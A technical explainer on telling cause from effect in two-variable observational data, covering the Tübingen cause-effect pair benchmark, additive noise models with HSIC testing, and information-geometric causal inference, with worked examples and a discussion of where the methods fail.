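# Telling cause from effect in observational data: additive noise models, information-geometric causal inference and the Tübingen cause-effect pairs

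## The two-variable problem and the Tübingen pairs

Bivariate causal discovery is the problem of deciding, from joint measurements of two variables, which one influences the other. It matters where an experiment would be too expensive, harmful or technically impossible. Researchers test methods for it on a collection of real datasets that a group in Tübingen, Germany, has been building since 2008. The first dataset gives the altitude of 349 German weather stations and the mean annual temperature at each from 1961 to 1990. The higher stations are colder, by roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres. Altitude influences temperature and not the other way round, but a method has to infer this from the unlabelled numbers alone. A dataset like this, in which people know or agree which variable is the cause, is called a cause-effect pair.

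### What counts as a cause

The main study of the subject is *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* by Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2016. They define cause in terms of intervention. X causes Y if setting X to different values from outside, while leaving the rest of the system alone, changes the distribution of Y. Altitude causes temperature in this sense, because a thermometer lifted by a balloon shows a lower temperature. Temperature doesn't cause altitude, because heating the ground around a weather station doesn't change the station's altitude.

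Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that value. The coldest stations in the German data are at high altitudes, so you can tell a good deal about a station's altitude from its temperature, and P(altitude | temperature = t) changes with t. But changing a station's temperature would not change its altitude, so P(altitude | do(temperature = t)), the distribution after someone sets the temperature to t, is the same for every t. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two values when no one intervenes, determines only the first of these conditional distributions.

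A dependence between X and Y can have several explanations, alone or in combination:

- X causes Y.
- Y causes X.
- Each causes the other. Global warming melts sea ice, and with less ice to reflect sunlight the planet warms further.
- A confounder, a third variable, influences both. Countries with more breeding storks have more births, and land area probably explains why.
- The data contain only cases selected by a common effect of X and Y. A mechanic who sees only cars that do not start will find that the ones with a good battery tend to have a broken starter, although neither part affects the other.

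Mooij and colleagues allow only the first two explanations, which they acknowledge simplifies the problem a great deal. The usual problem in epidemiology or economics is different, because the researcher often knows which way an effect would run and wants to know whether a confounder explains the data instead. They do not claim that their methods can answer that question. Someone who ran one of the methods on storks and births would normally still get a causal direction as the result.

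### Why the joint distribution does not settle the direction

Many causal discovery algorithms test conditional independence, that is, whether two variables stop being dependent once a third is held fixed. Given enough variables, the pattern of these independences rules out some causal graphs. With only two variables, there is no third to hold fixed, and we would expect X and Y to be dependent whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

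If X causes Y, then Y should be a function of X and a noise input independent of X. Checking whether such a model exists can't identify the causal direction, because one exists in both directions, at least for any joint distribution with a positive density. For example, each station's temperature can be converted to its percentile among stations at the same altitude. At every altitude these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of altitude. Altitude and percentile together determine the exact temperature, which makes temperature a function of altitude and independent noise. Similarly, using each station's altitude percentile among stations with the same temperature makes altitude a function of temperature and independent noise. The two models give the same joint distribution of altitude and temperature but predict different effects of interventions.

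The textbook case needs no percentiles. Let X and E be independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = X + E.

Y then has variance 2, and its covariance with X is 1, so the best linear prediction of X from Y is 0.5Y. Call the remainder E' = X − 0.5Y. Substituting for Y gives E' = 0.5X − 0.5E, which has variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its covariance with Y is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means full independence. So

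X = 0.5Y + E', with E' independent of Y,

describes the same data exactly as well. If the first equation is the causal one, setting Y to 10 leaves X with mean 0. If the second is, setting Y to 10 moves the mean of X to 5. No quantity of observational data can tell which forecast is right. In the terminology of the field, the direction is not identifiable: the joint distribution and the stated assumptions do not together determine it.

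Real data can come close to this case. In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), a likelihood ratio test failed to determine the direction for more than 60 of 98 Tübingen pairs at the 5 per cent level. The paper attributes this to strong linear relations, citing an average correlation of 0.49 in those pairs. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because a correlation of 0.49 is moderate, the direction of a linear relation can still be identified if the distributions are far enough from Gaussian, and a small sample can also leave a test undecided.

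### The independence of cause and mechanism

To get any further, a method has to assume something about how causes and effects are related. The methods in this family all assume that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns cause into effect carry no information about each other.

*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) illustrates this with a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns each one into a value of Y. If the source and the machine were designed independently, the best description of the pair is a description of the source followed by a description of the machine. In the weather data, the source is the weather service's choice of sites and the machine is the physics of the atmosphere. If the service had built many more stations in the Alps, the distribution of altitudes would be different,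 but air would still cool by about a degree per 100 metres.

We can also describe the same data backwards, as a distribution of temperatures and a distribution of altitudes for each temperature. The extra Alpine stations would change both parts, because there would be more cold readings and a reading of any given temperature would be more likely to come from a mountain. Since both parts depend on a common fact, describing them separately repeats some information, so the backward description tends to be longer.

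The formal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) counts two mechanisms as independent if knowing the shortest description of one does not help to compress the other. Mooij and colleagues note that if the cause's distribution and the mechanism are independent in this sense, their complexities add up to no more than those of the effect's distribution and the backward mechanism. The two sums can be equal, as in the Gaussian example, where both directions consist of a bell curve and a straight line with Gaussian noise.

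Independence of cause and mechanism gives a reason to look for simplicity in P(effect | cause) rather than in P(cause | effect). Occam's razor does not, as *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (2009) explains, because a general preference for simple models favours neither conditional. The same paper notes that the independence principle is hard to make precise. The principle also has consequences outside causal discovery, and *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) mentions one for machine learning with unlabelled data. Extra measurements of the cause alone should not help predict the effect, while extra measurements of the effect alone may help predict the cause.

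No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so every practical method uses something cruder instead. Additive noise models require the noise to be added to a function of the cause, and information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) compares the shape of the function with the distribution of the cause. The assumption may also be false. It looks reasonable for weather stations, but less so for horsepower and acceleration, one of the Tübingen pairs, because a car maker may pick an engine to reach a certain acceleration.

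### How the collection grew

Joris Mooij and Dominik Janzing started the collection in the Empirical Inference department of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. The causality group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in the same city, later continued it.

It began as eight pairs that Mooij and Janzing set for a causality challenge at a 2008 NIPS workshop, with the directions hidden from the entrants. *Distinguishing between cause and effect* (Mooij and Janzing, 2010) describes the task. Four pairs came from the weather stations, three from measurements of abalone (a sea snail), and one from US census data on age and hourly wage. Of the six entries, the winning one, by Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen, got all eight directions right, and the weakest got two. Several pairs had a variable in common, which one group used in its solution and which Mooij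 and Janzing regarded as a weakness of the task. They also thought eight pairs were too few for firm conclusions.

Version 1.0, which Mooij and colleagues document pair by pair, has 100 pairs from 37 source datasets. The criteria for including a pair were these:

- It should have at least a few hundred samples.
- The values should be real numbers or vectors of real numbers. (The 2008 task had insisted on continuous values.)
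- There should be a significant cause-effect relationship between the variables.
- The direction should be known, or obvious from what the variables mean.

Some pairs do not strictly meet the first criterion. The geyser pair, which relates the length of an Old Faithful eruption to the wait for the next one, has 194 samples, and one of two pairs that Janzing recorded on a ball track has 94. The collection also includes pairs that share variables, and evaluators usually give these less weight.

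The Max Planck Institute's *Database with cause-effect pairs* now lists 108 pairs. Most of the later additions come from Janzing's own small experiments, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Cause-effect pairs from MPI Tübingen Collection* (2023). One relates the speed of a Stirling engine to the temperature of the cup of hot water that drives it.

The collection is still the de facto real-world benchmark for the problem, according to *One Ruler* (2026), a re-evaluation of methods on these pairs. The paper finds, however, that studies use anywhere from 95 to 108 of the pairs. Researchers leave out different ones. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026), for example, drops pairs with vector-valued or binary variables and keeps 99.

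### How sure the directions are

A few pairs come from experiments in which researchers intervened on one of the variables. In one psychology experiment, researchers blended photographs of faces along a scale from female to male, chose a point on the scale and asked people which sex they saw. For most of the other pairs, Mooij and colleagues had to argue for the causal direction from the meaning of the variables and how the data arose.

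The causal direction is often easy to argue. Nobody can set a person's age, but waiting a few years is close to doing so, and it changes a child's height. Making someone taller would not make them older. For altitude and temperature, the authors also considered latitude as a confounder. Germany's mountains and its warmest low-lying places are both in the south, so latitude alone should make temperature rise with altitude. In the data, temperature falls with altitude, which suggests that the direct effect of altitude is stronger than the effect of latitude.

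Other pairs are open to dispute. Eight of them compare the latitude of a country's capital with life expectancy, for men and for women in four different periods. Life expectancy clearly does not affect a capital's latitude, but it is harder to establish that latitude affects life expectancy. The published justification is that it does so through natural resources, neighbouring economies and climate. Another pair has monthly sunspot numbers as the cause of global mean temperature. The published justification cites a correlation with a p-value below 0.0001, which is hard to trust because successive months resemble each other in both series. It also treats sunspots as a proxy for solar activity, so they are not quite the cause themselves.

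The stock returns are probably the weakest case. The collection lists Hang Seng Bank's returns as a cause of HSBC's because HSBC owns 60 per cent of the bank. But news about the Hong Kong market is a confounder, since it would move both shares on the same day. Another pair lists the returns of Cheung Kong, a Hong Kong company, as a cause of those of the property company Sun Hung Kai, based on little more than the argument that Sun Hung Kai's shares probably depend on other major stocks.

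Mooij and colleagues reach many of these verdicts by ruling out that Y causes X, which leaves X as the cause because the task allows only two answers. This does not rule out explanations that the task sets aside, such as selection and feedback. In the diabetes data, which cover only women aged 21 or over, they accept that selection might account for the dependence between age and insulin. For temperatures inside and outside a house, they accept that influence runs both ways and label the direction they expect to be stronger. The benchmark therefore contains pairs that break the assumptions of the methods it tests. When a method's answer differs from the label on such a pair, the error may be in either one, and the institute does not guarantee on its page that every label is correct.

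For some variables, even defining "cause" is hard. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) argue in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* that the usual definition is circular. An action counts as an intervention on X only if it affects everything else through X, and checking this already requires a causal model. In one pair, for example, national income per person is the listed cause of life expectancy. A government can change taxes or hospital budgets, but either may affect health by routes other than income.

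The methods also treat the rows of a dataset as independent draws from one fixed distribution. In *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) concluded that 15.3 per cent of the collection's datasets are time series, 74.4 per cent are better described as exchangeable, and the remaining 10.3 per cent have no clear hidden variable of unknown distribution. Rows are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Independent draws have this property, but so do some dependent ones. Suppose a coin toss picks one of two urns, the first with 90 per cent black balls and the second with 10 per cent, and balls are drawn from the chosen urn one at a time, with each put back before the next draw. Reordering the results doesn't change their probability. But the chance of black is 50 per cent on the first draw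 and 82 per cent on the second if the first was black, because the first ball is evidence about which urn was picked.

These percentages cannot be shares of the 108 pairs, since the paper's pair-by-pair list marks only nine or ten as time series. The list also counts the monthly sunspot data as exchangeable, so the figure for time series may well be too low. For someone with a single dataset, the exchangeable label changes little, because all the observations were drawn from the same distribution. Brogueira and Figueiredo note that one realization is not enough to test the extra asymmetry that exchangeable data offer. Time series are the more practical worry. A thousand consecutive days hold less information than a thousand independent ones, and a test of independence that ignores this will tend to find dependence too often.

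## Testing each direction with an additive noise model

The percentile construction showed that some function with independent noise fits in both directions, so a method has to restrict how the noise may enter. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues proposed one such restriction in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (2009). In an additive noise model (ANM) from X to Y,

Y = f(X) + E, with E independent of X.

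The function f can have any shape and the noise E any distribution, but X may only shift the distribution of Y up or down, without widening, narrowing or skewing it. In the weather data, this would mean that temperatures scatter around their average in the same way at every altitude.

### The procedure

1. Regress Y on X, which gives a predicted value of Y for each value of X.
2. Subtract the predictions from Y, and measure how strongly these residuals depend on X.
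3. Swap the roles: regress X on Y, and measure how strongly those residuals depend on Y.
4. Choose the direction with less dependence.

The regression should estimate the mean output at each input value. Mooij and colleagues show that an additive noise model from X to Y exists exactly when Y minus its mean given X has a finite mean and is independent of X.

Nine points are enough to see the asymmetry. Let X be 0, 1 or 2 and E be −1, 0 or 1, with all nine combinations equally likely, and let Y = X² + E. In the forward direction, the mean of Y is 0, 1 or 4, and the residuals are −1, 0 and 1 at every X. They are independent of X. The backward direction looks like this:

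| Y | Values of X | Mean of X | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The backward residual is always zero when Y is 4 and never zero when Y is 0, so it depends on Y, and the procedure chooses X → Y. The residuals are still uncorrelated with Y, as they always are when the regression gives the exact conditional mean. The method therefore needs a measure that detects any kind of dependence.

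### Why the backward model usually fails

A given amount of noise in Y corresponds to a narrower range of X where f is steep than where it is flat, so the backward residuals of a curved relationship tend to be more spread out at some values of Y than at others. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so any asymmetry has to come from the distributions of X and E. If both are uniform, for example, an extreme value of Y is only possible when X and E are both near their limits, which leaves little uncertainty about X.

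The 2009 identifiability theorem makes this precise. Suppose that f and all the densities are three times differentiable and that the densities are positive everywhere. Write ξ for the logarithm of the density of X, ν for the logarithm of the density of E, and primes for derivatives. If the data also satisfy an ANM from Y to X, then

ξ''' = ξ''·(f''/f' − ν'''f'/ν'') − 2ν''f''f' + ν'f''' + ν'ν'''f''f'/ν'' − ν'(f'')²/f'

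for all x and y at which ν''f' is not zero. Here ξ and f are functions of x, and ν is a function of y − f(x).

When the function and the noise distribution are fixed, the equation relates the third derivative of ξ to its second derivative, so the value, slope and curvature of ξ at one point determine the rest of ξ. Under a mild further condition, the cause distributions that allow a backward model all lie in a three-dimensional space, whereas the space of all possible cause distributions is infinite-dimensional. The direction is "generically" identifiable in this sense.

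The Gaussian case shows how restrictive the equation is. If X and E are both Gaussian with variance 1, then ξ'' = ν'' = −1, the third derivatives of ξ and ν are zero, and ν' = −e, where e is the value of the noise. The equation becomes

0 = f''·(2f' − 1/f') + e·((f'')²/f' − f''').

At any x, the noise can take any value, so both terms must be zero. The first term is zero only where f'' = 0 or where f' is one of two constants, and in either case f is a straight line. So when the cause and noise are Gaussian, the direction is identifiable whenever f is not a straight line.

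The theorem is about distributions, not causes. Mooij and colleagues make a separate, empirical assumption that if an ANM fits in only one direction, that direction is probably the causal one. This could be wrong, since Y might cause X through a non-additive mechanism and the resulting distribution might still fit an ANM from X to Y. But that would require a special match between the distribution of Y and the mechanism, which the independence of cause and mechanism makes unlikely.

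### The exceptions

Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, worked out what the exceptions look like. They studied a broader model, Y = f₂(f₁(X) + E), in which an invertible function f₂ can represent, say, distortion by a measuring instrument. (This is the model that won the 2008 challenge.) An ANM is the special case without distortion. If the noise density is positive everywhere and ν'' is zero at isolated points at most, an ANM that also fits backwards must belong to one of five classes:

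| Class | Noise | Cause | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Gaussian | Gaussian | Linear |
| II | Log-mix-lin-exp | Log-mix-lin-exp | Linear |
| III | Log-mix-lin-exp | One-sided asymptotically exponential, but not log-mix-lin-exp | Strictly monotonic, flattening out at one end |
| IV | Log-mix-lin-exp | Generalized mixture of two exponentials | As in III |
| V | Generalized mixture of two exponentials | Two-sided asymptotically exponential | As in III |

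The names describe the density p(v):

- *Log-mix-lin-exp*: log p(v) = c₁·exp(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄. The Gumbel distribution, common in the study of extreme values, is an example.
- *Generalized mixture of two exponentials*: p(v) is proportional to (c₁·exp(c₂v) + c₃·exp(c₄v)) raised to some power c₅.
- *Asymptotically exponential*: the slope of log p(v) approaches a non-zero constant, at one end for "one-sided" and at both ends for "two-sided".

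Membership of a class is necessary for a backward model but not sufficient. Hoyer and colleagues give an example from class II: if X and E both have the standard Gumbel distribution and Y = −X + E, then X = log(1 + exp(−Y)) plus noise independent of Y. The example depends on the exact slope. By a condition that Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) derive in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, changing the slope from −1 to −1.1 removes the backward model. (Their restatement of the five classes swaps the cause and noise columns in III to V, though their own worked example agrees with the original.)

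The direction is identifiable if f is not invertible, meaning that two values of the cause give the same average effect. It is also identifiable if f is nonlinear and the noise is Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the cause.

All this assumes that the noise can take any value. Hoyer and colleagues construct a counterexample in which X falls in one of two separate ranges, f is constant within each range, and the noise is bounded. The data then form two square blocks, which can look identical after swapping X and Y. Real data in two tight clusters may closely resemble this case.

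### Tests on simulated and real data

Hoyer and colleagues first simulated Y = X + bX³ + E with 300 points per dataset. They rejected a direction if a test at the 2 per cent significance level found that the residuals depended on the supposed cause. When b was zero and the variables were Gaussian, the method could not tell the directions apart, as the theory predicts. It could tell them apart when the distributions were far enough from Gaussian or b was far enough from zero, including positive values of b, for which the function is invertible.

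They then tested both directions on real data. A small p-value means that the residuals depend on the input, which counts against the model.

| Model | p-value | p-value of the reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a geyser eruption → wait for the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Age of an abalone (shell rings) → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Wait for an eruption → length of that eruption | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

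In the first three rows, the model in the expected direction fits far better than its reverse. But at the 2 per cent level used in the simulations, the test would reject both directions for the altitude pair. The abalone model is not quite true, because the spread of lengths varies with age, but it still passes. The test used only 500 of the animals, and a test on a larger sample might have rejected the model.

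The last row pairs each wait with the eruption that follows it, and neither model fits. Simply choosing the direction with the larger p-value would lead to the conclusion that an eruption's length causes the wait before it.

### Fitting the function and measuring dependence

In principle, any flexible regression method can be used. The usual choice is Gaussian process regression, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs and estimates from the data how smooth the function is and how noisy the measurements are. It normally assumes Gaussian noise, although the ANM does not. Hoyer and colleagues found this acceptable when the noise is not too far from Gaussian, and suggested other methods for data with significant outliers. They got similar results with two other regression methods.

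Too much smoothing makes the fitted curve too stiff and leaves a pattern in the residuals, which can make the test reject a true model. If there is so little smoothing that the curve goes through every point, the residuals are close to zero and a false model can pass the test.

To measure dependence, Hoyer and colleagues used the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For N inputs x₁, …, x_N and residuals e₁, …, e_N, the estimate is

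HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (N − 1)²,

where K and L are N × N tables of similarities. The entry K_ij = exp(−(x_i − x_j)²/ℓ²) is 1 if two inputs are equal and close to 0 if they are far apart, and L contains the same for the residuals. The matrix H has 1 − 1/N on the diagonal and −1/N elsewhere, and multiplying by it subtracts row and column averages. The estimate is large when the pattern of similarity among the inputs matches the pattern among the residuals. With this kernel (the similarity function), the true HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent.

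The bandwidth ℓ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. If ℓ is tiny, each point is similar only to itself, and if it is huge, all points are similar. The standard rule sets ℓ to the median of the non-zero distances between points, computed separately for the inputs and the residuals. In the nine-point example, with the exact means as predictions, the bandwidth is 2 for Y and 0.5 for the backward residuals. HSIC is then about 0.046 in the backward direction and exactly 0 in the forward direction.

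We can compare the two directions using either the HSIC value or its p-value. The p-value accounts for differences between variables in the range of HSIC values expected under independence. On large datasets, however, the p-values for the two directions may both be too small for a computer to tell apart. Mooij and colleagues got very similar results with either measure.

They also compared running the regression and the test on the same data with running each on a separate half. With a split, a curve that overfits the first half gains no advantage on the second, but each step has only half the points.

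Other scores use entropy instead of measuring dependence directly. The entropy of the input plus the entropy of the residuals equals the entropy of the joint distribution plus the mutual information between input and residuals. The joint entropy is the same in both directions, so the direction with the smaller sum has less dependence. If everything is Gaussian, adding the logarithms of the two variances is enough. Entropy is faster to estimate than HSIC, but many estimators do badly on rounded data.

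### Consistency and the significance threshold

Mooij and colleagues proved in 2016 that a version of the procedure is consistent, which means that the probability of choosing the right direction approaches 1 as the sample grows. The theorem has these conditions:

- The data are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies an ANM in exactly one direction.
- The score is the HSIC value with a fixed kernel that is bounded, non-negative and does not change too abruptly, and that lets HSIC detect every kind of dependence. A Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth qualifies.
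- In both directions, the average squared difference between the fitted and the true regression function, at the points used for the test, goes to zero.

With split data, many standard regression methods meet the last condition. When the same data are used twice, good predictions on new points aren't enough. Mooij and colleagues describe a regression method that adds a very narrow spike of height 1 to a good curve at every training point. The spikes hardly affect predictions for new points, but they make every residual on the training data wrong by about 1.

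The theorem does not cover the most common set-up. Mooij and colleagues knew of no consistency result for bandwidths chosen from the data, and they did not show that Gaussian process regression meets the theorem's last condition when the same data are used for both the regression and the test.

The proof only needs to compare two HSIC values. Deciding whether one direction fits is harder, because the test uses estimated residuals:

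estimated residual = E + (f(X) − fitted f(X)).

The term in brackets is a function of X, so an error in the fitted function makes the estimated residuals depend on X even if the model is true. The proof shows that the resulting error in HSIC is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the regression, so it vanishes as the sample grows. But the threshold of an ordinary independence test also shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/N, and the regression error usually shrinks more slowly. The test may therefore reject a true model. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theory for choosing a threshold that would prevent this, so they instead assumed that exactly one direction satisfies an ANM.

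### How failure shows

That assumption always produces an answer, even when neither model fits. Hoyer and colleagues' original procedure allowed for no answer, and Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, develop this into a formal test of each direction:

| | Test rejects Y → X | Test does not reject Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| **Test rejects X → Y** | No decision: the model is probably wrong | Favours Y → X |
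| **Test does not reject X → Y** | Favours X → Y | No decision: too little data, or a direction that is not identifiable |

They also repeat both tests on many random resamples of the rows and report how often each outcome occurs. For linear models, they use a test that accounts for the residuals being estimates, which addresses the threshold problem.

Their simulations compare this with DirectLiNGAM, a common method that fits a straight line in each direction and always picks one direction. Each setting had 100 datasets of 3,000 points in which X caused Y. When the true relationship was a power curve with exponent 1.5, DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction every time, including on every resample. Resampling shows whether an answer is stable, so it doesn't reveal a systematic error. The two-test method rejected both directions every time. When everything was linear and Gaussian, DirectLiNGAM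 chose the right direction about half the time, while the two-test method made no decision.

With slightly non-Gaussian noise, the two-test method gave fewer correct answers than DirectLiNGAM because it sometimes abstained. It was right in 70 per cent of datasets and made no decision in the rest, while DirectLiNGAM was right in 96 per cent.

Noise whose spread varies with the cause, as with the abalone, is probably the most important violation in practice. Suppose the nine points came from Y = X² + (1 + X)·E instead. The forward residuals are −1, 0 and 1 at X = 0, but −3, 0 and 3 at X = 2, so they depend on X. The backward residuals still depend on Y. With enough data, the test would reject both directions, and a method forced to choose one would be comparing two wrong models. Plotting the residuals against the input usually reveals the problem, because the points fan out.

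A location-scale noise model allows for this:

Y = f(X) + g(X)·E, with g positive and E independent of X.

The user estimates the spread g(X) as well as the mean, divides each residual by its estimated spread, and then tests for independence. In the example, dividing by 1 + X gives −1, 0 and 1 at every X again. No such rescaling works in the backward direction, because X has two possible values at Y = −1, three at Y = 1 and only one at every other Y. But the spread is harder to estimate than the mean, and a more flexible model will also fit more datasets in the wrong direction.

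For linear models there is a separate check. It isn't enough to see whether the regression line is straight, because even if Y is a linear function of X plus noise, the regression of X on Y is often curved. Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models*, test the moments of the data instead. Centre both variables, and write m with subscripts for average products, so that m_xxy is the average of X·X·Y. Under a linear model without confounders, the matrix

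| | | |
|---|---|---|
| m_xx | m_xy | m_yy |
| m_xxx | m_xxy | m_xyy |
| m_xxy | m_xyy | m_yyy |

has determinant zero. If Y = aX + E, for example, every row is a combination of (1, a, a²) and (0, 0, 1). The condition is the same if Y causes X, so the test checks the linear model without choosing a direction. Data from a linear Gaussian model pass, although their direction is not identifiable. A version that allows for one confounder uses moments of the third to fifth order, which take more data to estimate well.

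Prakash and colleagues applied the linear version of their two-test method to three Tübingen pairs that looked roughly linear. DirectLiNGAM got all three wrong. On the first ball-track pair, with 94 runs, the two-test method favoured the right direction, but it did so in only 62 per cent of resamples and rejected both directions in 29 per cent. On the second, with 202 runs, it rejected neither direction. For daily temperature and ozone in a Swiss town, it rejected both. Schkoda and Drton had found that a linear model becomes tenable for the ozone data with one confounder added, and sunshine would be an obvious candidate. But the result could also arise because the data are a time series, and rejecting both directions does not show which assumption failed.

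## Inferring direction from the shape of the function

The additive noise test cannot choose a direction if Y = f(X) exactly and f is invertible, because the residuals are zero in both directions and both models fit perfectly. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues proposed a method for this case, information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012), first presented at a conference in 2010. IGCI checks whether the data are dense where the function is steep.

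### The assumption

Let X and Y both range from 0 to 1, and let f be an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Write p(x) for the density of X and f'(x) for the slope of f. If X causes Y, IGCI assumes that, at least approximately,

∫ log f'(x)·p(x) dx = ∫ log f'(x) dx,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The left side is the average log slope at the data points, and the right side is the average over the whole interval. Their difference is the covariance between log f'(x) and p(x) when x is spread evenly over the interval. The assumption is therefore that the log slope is uncorrelated with the density of the cause, which is one way of turning the independence of cause and mechanism into something a computer can calculate.

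If this independence holds from X to Y, it fails from Y to X unless f is a straight line. Suppose X is spread evenly. Where f is flat, a wide range of X values lands in a narrow range of Y, so the density of Y, which is p(y) = p(x)/f'(x) at y = f(x), is high there. The inverse function is also steep there, because its slope is 1/f'(x). Someone who took Y for the cause would find that its density peaks where the supposed mechanism is steep, which would be a strange coincidence if the two were independent.

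X doesn't have to be spread evenly for this. Given the assumption, a change of variables shows that the covariance between the density of Y and the log slope of the inverse function is

∫ (f'(x) − 1)·log f'(x) dx.

Both factors are positive where the slope is above 1 and negative where it is below 1, so the integral is positive unless the slope is 1 everywhere.

### The score

IGCI uses the left side of the assumption as its score:

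C = average of log f'(X) = H(Y) − H(X).

Here H is the differential entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. On the interval from 0 to 1, its maximum is zero, reached by the uniform distribution. The second equality comes from taking logarithms of both sides of p(y) = p(x)/f'(x) and averaging over the data.

The slope of f averages 1 over the interval because f rises from 0 to 1. The logarithm is concave, so the log slope averages at most log 1 = 0. If the assumption holds, C equals this average log slope, so it is negative for any curved f. Swapping X and Y reverses the sign. The method therefore infers that X causes Y if C is negative and that Y causes X if C is positive, so it treats the variable with the lower entropy as the effect.

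The entropy formula uses each column separately, so shuffling the rows of one column would destroy any relationship between the variables but leave C unchanged. For an increasing function without noise, ignoring the pairing loses no information. The lowest X must go with the lowest Y, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, so the two separate distributions determine f. With real data, however, the formula gives a direction for two unrelated variables just as readily as for a cause and its effect.

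### One function, two answers

Let Y = X², so that the slope is 2x. If X is uniform, then

C = ∫ log(2x) dx = log 2 − 1 = −0.307,

and IGCI correctly concludes that X causes Y. The squares pile up near 0, where the curve is flat.

Now let X have the density 3x², which is high near 1, where the curve is steep. Then

C = ∫ log(2x)·3x² dx = log 2 − 1/3 = 0.360,

and IGCI concludes that Y causes X. The mechanism is the same as before and there is no noise. But the assumption requires the average log slope at the data points to be −0.307, as it is over the whole interval, so the covariance is 0.667 instead of zero.

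No one can detect this violation from the data, because exactly the same data would arise if Y had the density 1.5√y and caused X = √Y. In that direction the covariance is −0.167, which is closer to zero. Someone who checked the assumption in both directions would become more confident in the wrong answer.

Daniušis and colleagues found the same failure in simulations. They drew X from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at 0 and 1. IGCI was wrong in all 100 repetitions when the bell was centred at 1 and the function was x² or x³. It was also wrong every time when the bell was centred at 0 and the function was a square root or cube root, both of which are steepest near 0. It was right every time for all four functions when the bell was centred in the middle of the interval. For wavier functions, assembled at random from five smooth steps, it was right in 85 to 100 per cent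 of repetitions, depending on the distribution of X.

### Running the method

1. Rescale both variables. For a uniform reference density, map the smallest value of each to 0 and the largest to 1. For a Gaussian reference density, give each variable a variance of 1.
2. Sort the N rows by X and compute Ĉ(X→Y) = (1/(N − 1))·Σ log(|y_{j+1} − y_j| / (x_{j+1} − x_j)), where the sum runs over neighbouring rows.
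3. Sort the rows by Y and compute Ĉ(Y→X) in the same way, with the roles swapped.
4. Choose the direction with the smaller value.

For example, if Y = X² is sampled at X = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slopes between neighbouring points are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and their logarithms average −0.223. The other direction gives 0.223, so the inferred direction is X → Y.

An entropy estimator can replace the slopes in steps 2 and 3. The simplest estimator averages the logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring values of a single variable. Without noise or repeated values, it gives the same score as the slopes. Both versions need little more than sorting, so IGCI is much faster than fitting and testing an ANM.

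### What goes wrong with real data

**Repeated values.** If two rows have the same X, the slope formula divides by zero, and if they have the same Y, it takes the logarithm of zero. Rounded measurements contain many such ties, which early implementations dropped. Mooij and colleagues instead weighted each distinct value of X by how often it occurred, which is cleaner but did no better in practice. Adding a little noise to break the ties can also fail. If two rows have the same X and their Y values differ by 0.1, noise of about 10⁻⁹ produces a slope of about 10⁸. The logarithm of that slope is about 18, while the whole score in the first example was −0.307. In the 2016 study, noise of this size reduced the accuracy of the slope version with a uniform reference to chance on the Tübingen pairs.

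**Outliers.** With a uniform reference, the two most extreme values of each variable set its scale, so an outlier generally makes its variable look more like the effect. If one outlier doubles the range of Y, for example, nearly all the rescaled slopes halve and C falls by about log 2 = 0.69, which would be enough to reverse the wrong answer in the second example.

As the sample grows, neighbouring values of X get closer together, but noise keeps their Y values apart. The slope estimate therefore grows without limit, and only the difference between the estimates for the two directions is meaningful. Janzing, Mooij and colleagues (2012), in *Information-geometric approach to inferring causal directions*, argue that this difference depends on the shape of the noise. Noise with a sharp peak and long tails tends to favour the right direction, while flat noise, such as uniform, tends to favour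 the wrong one. Their argument is partly heuristic, but their simulations are consistent with it.

The entropy version of IGCI with a Gaussian reference fails when Y is a linear function of a non-Gaussian X plus independent Gaussian noise. Y is then closer to Gaussian than X is, so the method infers that Y is the cause, and more data make this error more likely. An ANM can identify the correct direction from the same data.

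Daniušis and colleagues prove that the entropies stay in the right order if the noise variance is below a bound, which depends on how sharply the density of Y changes. In the first example, the density of Y rises so sharply at 0 that the bound is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee even for small noise.

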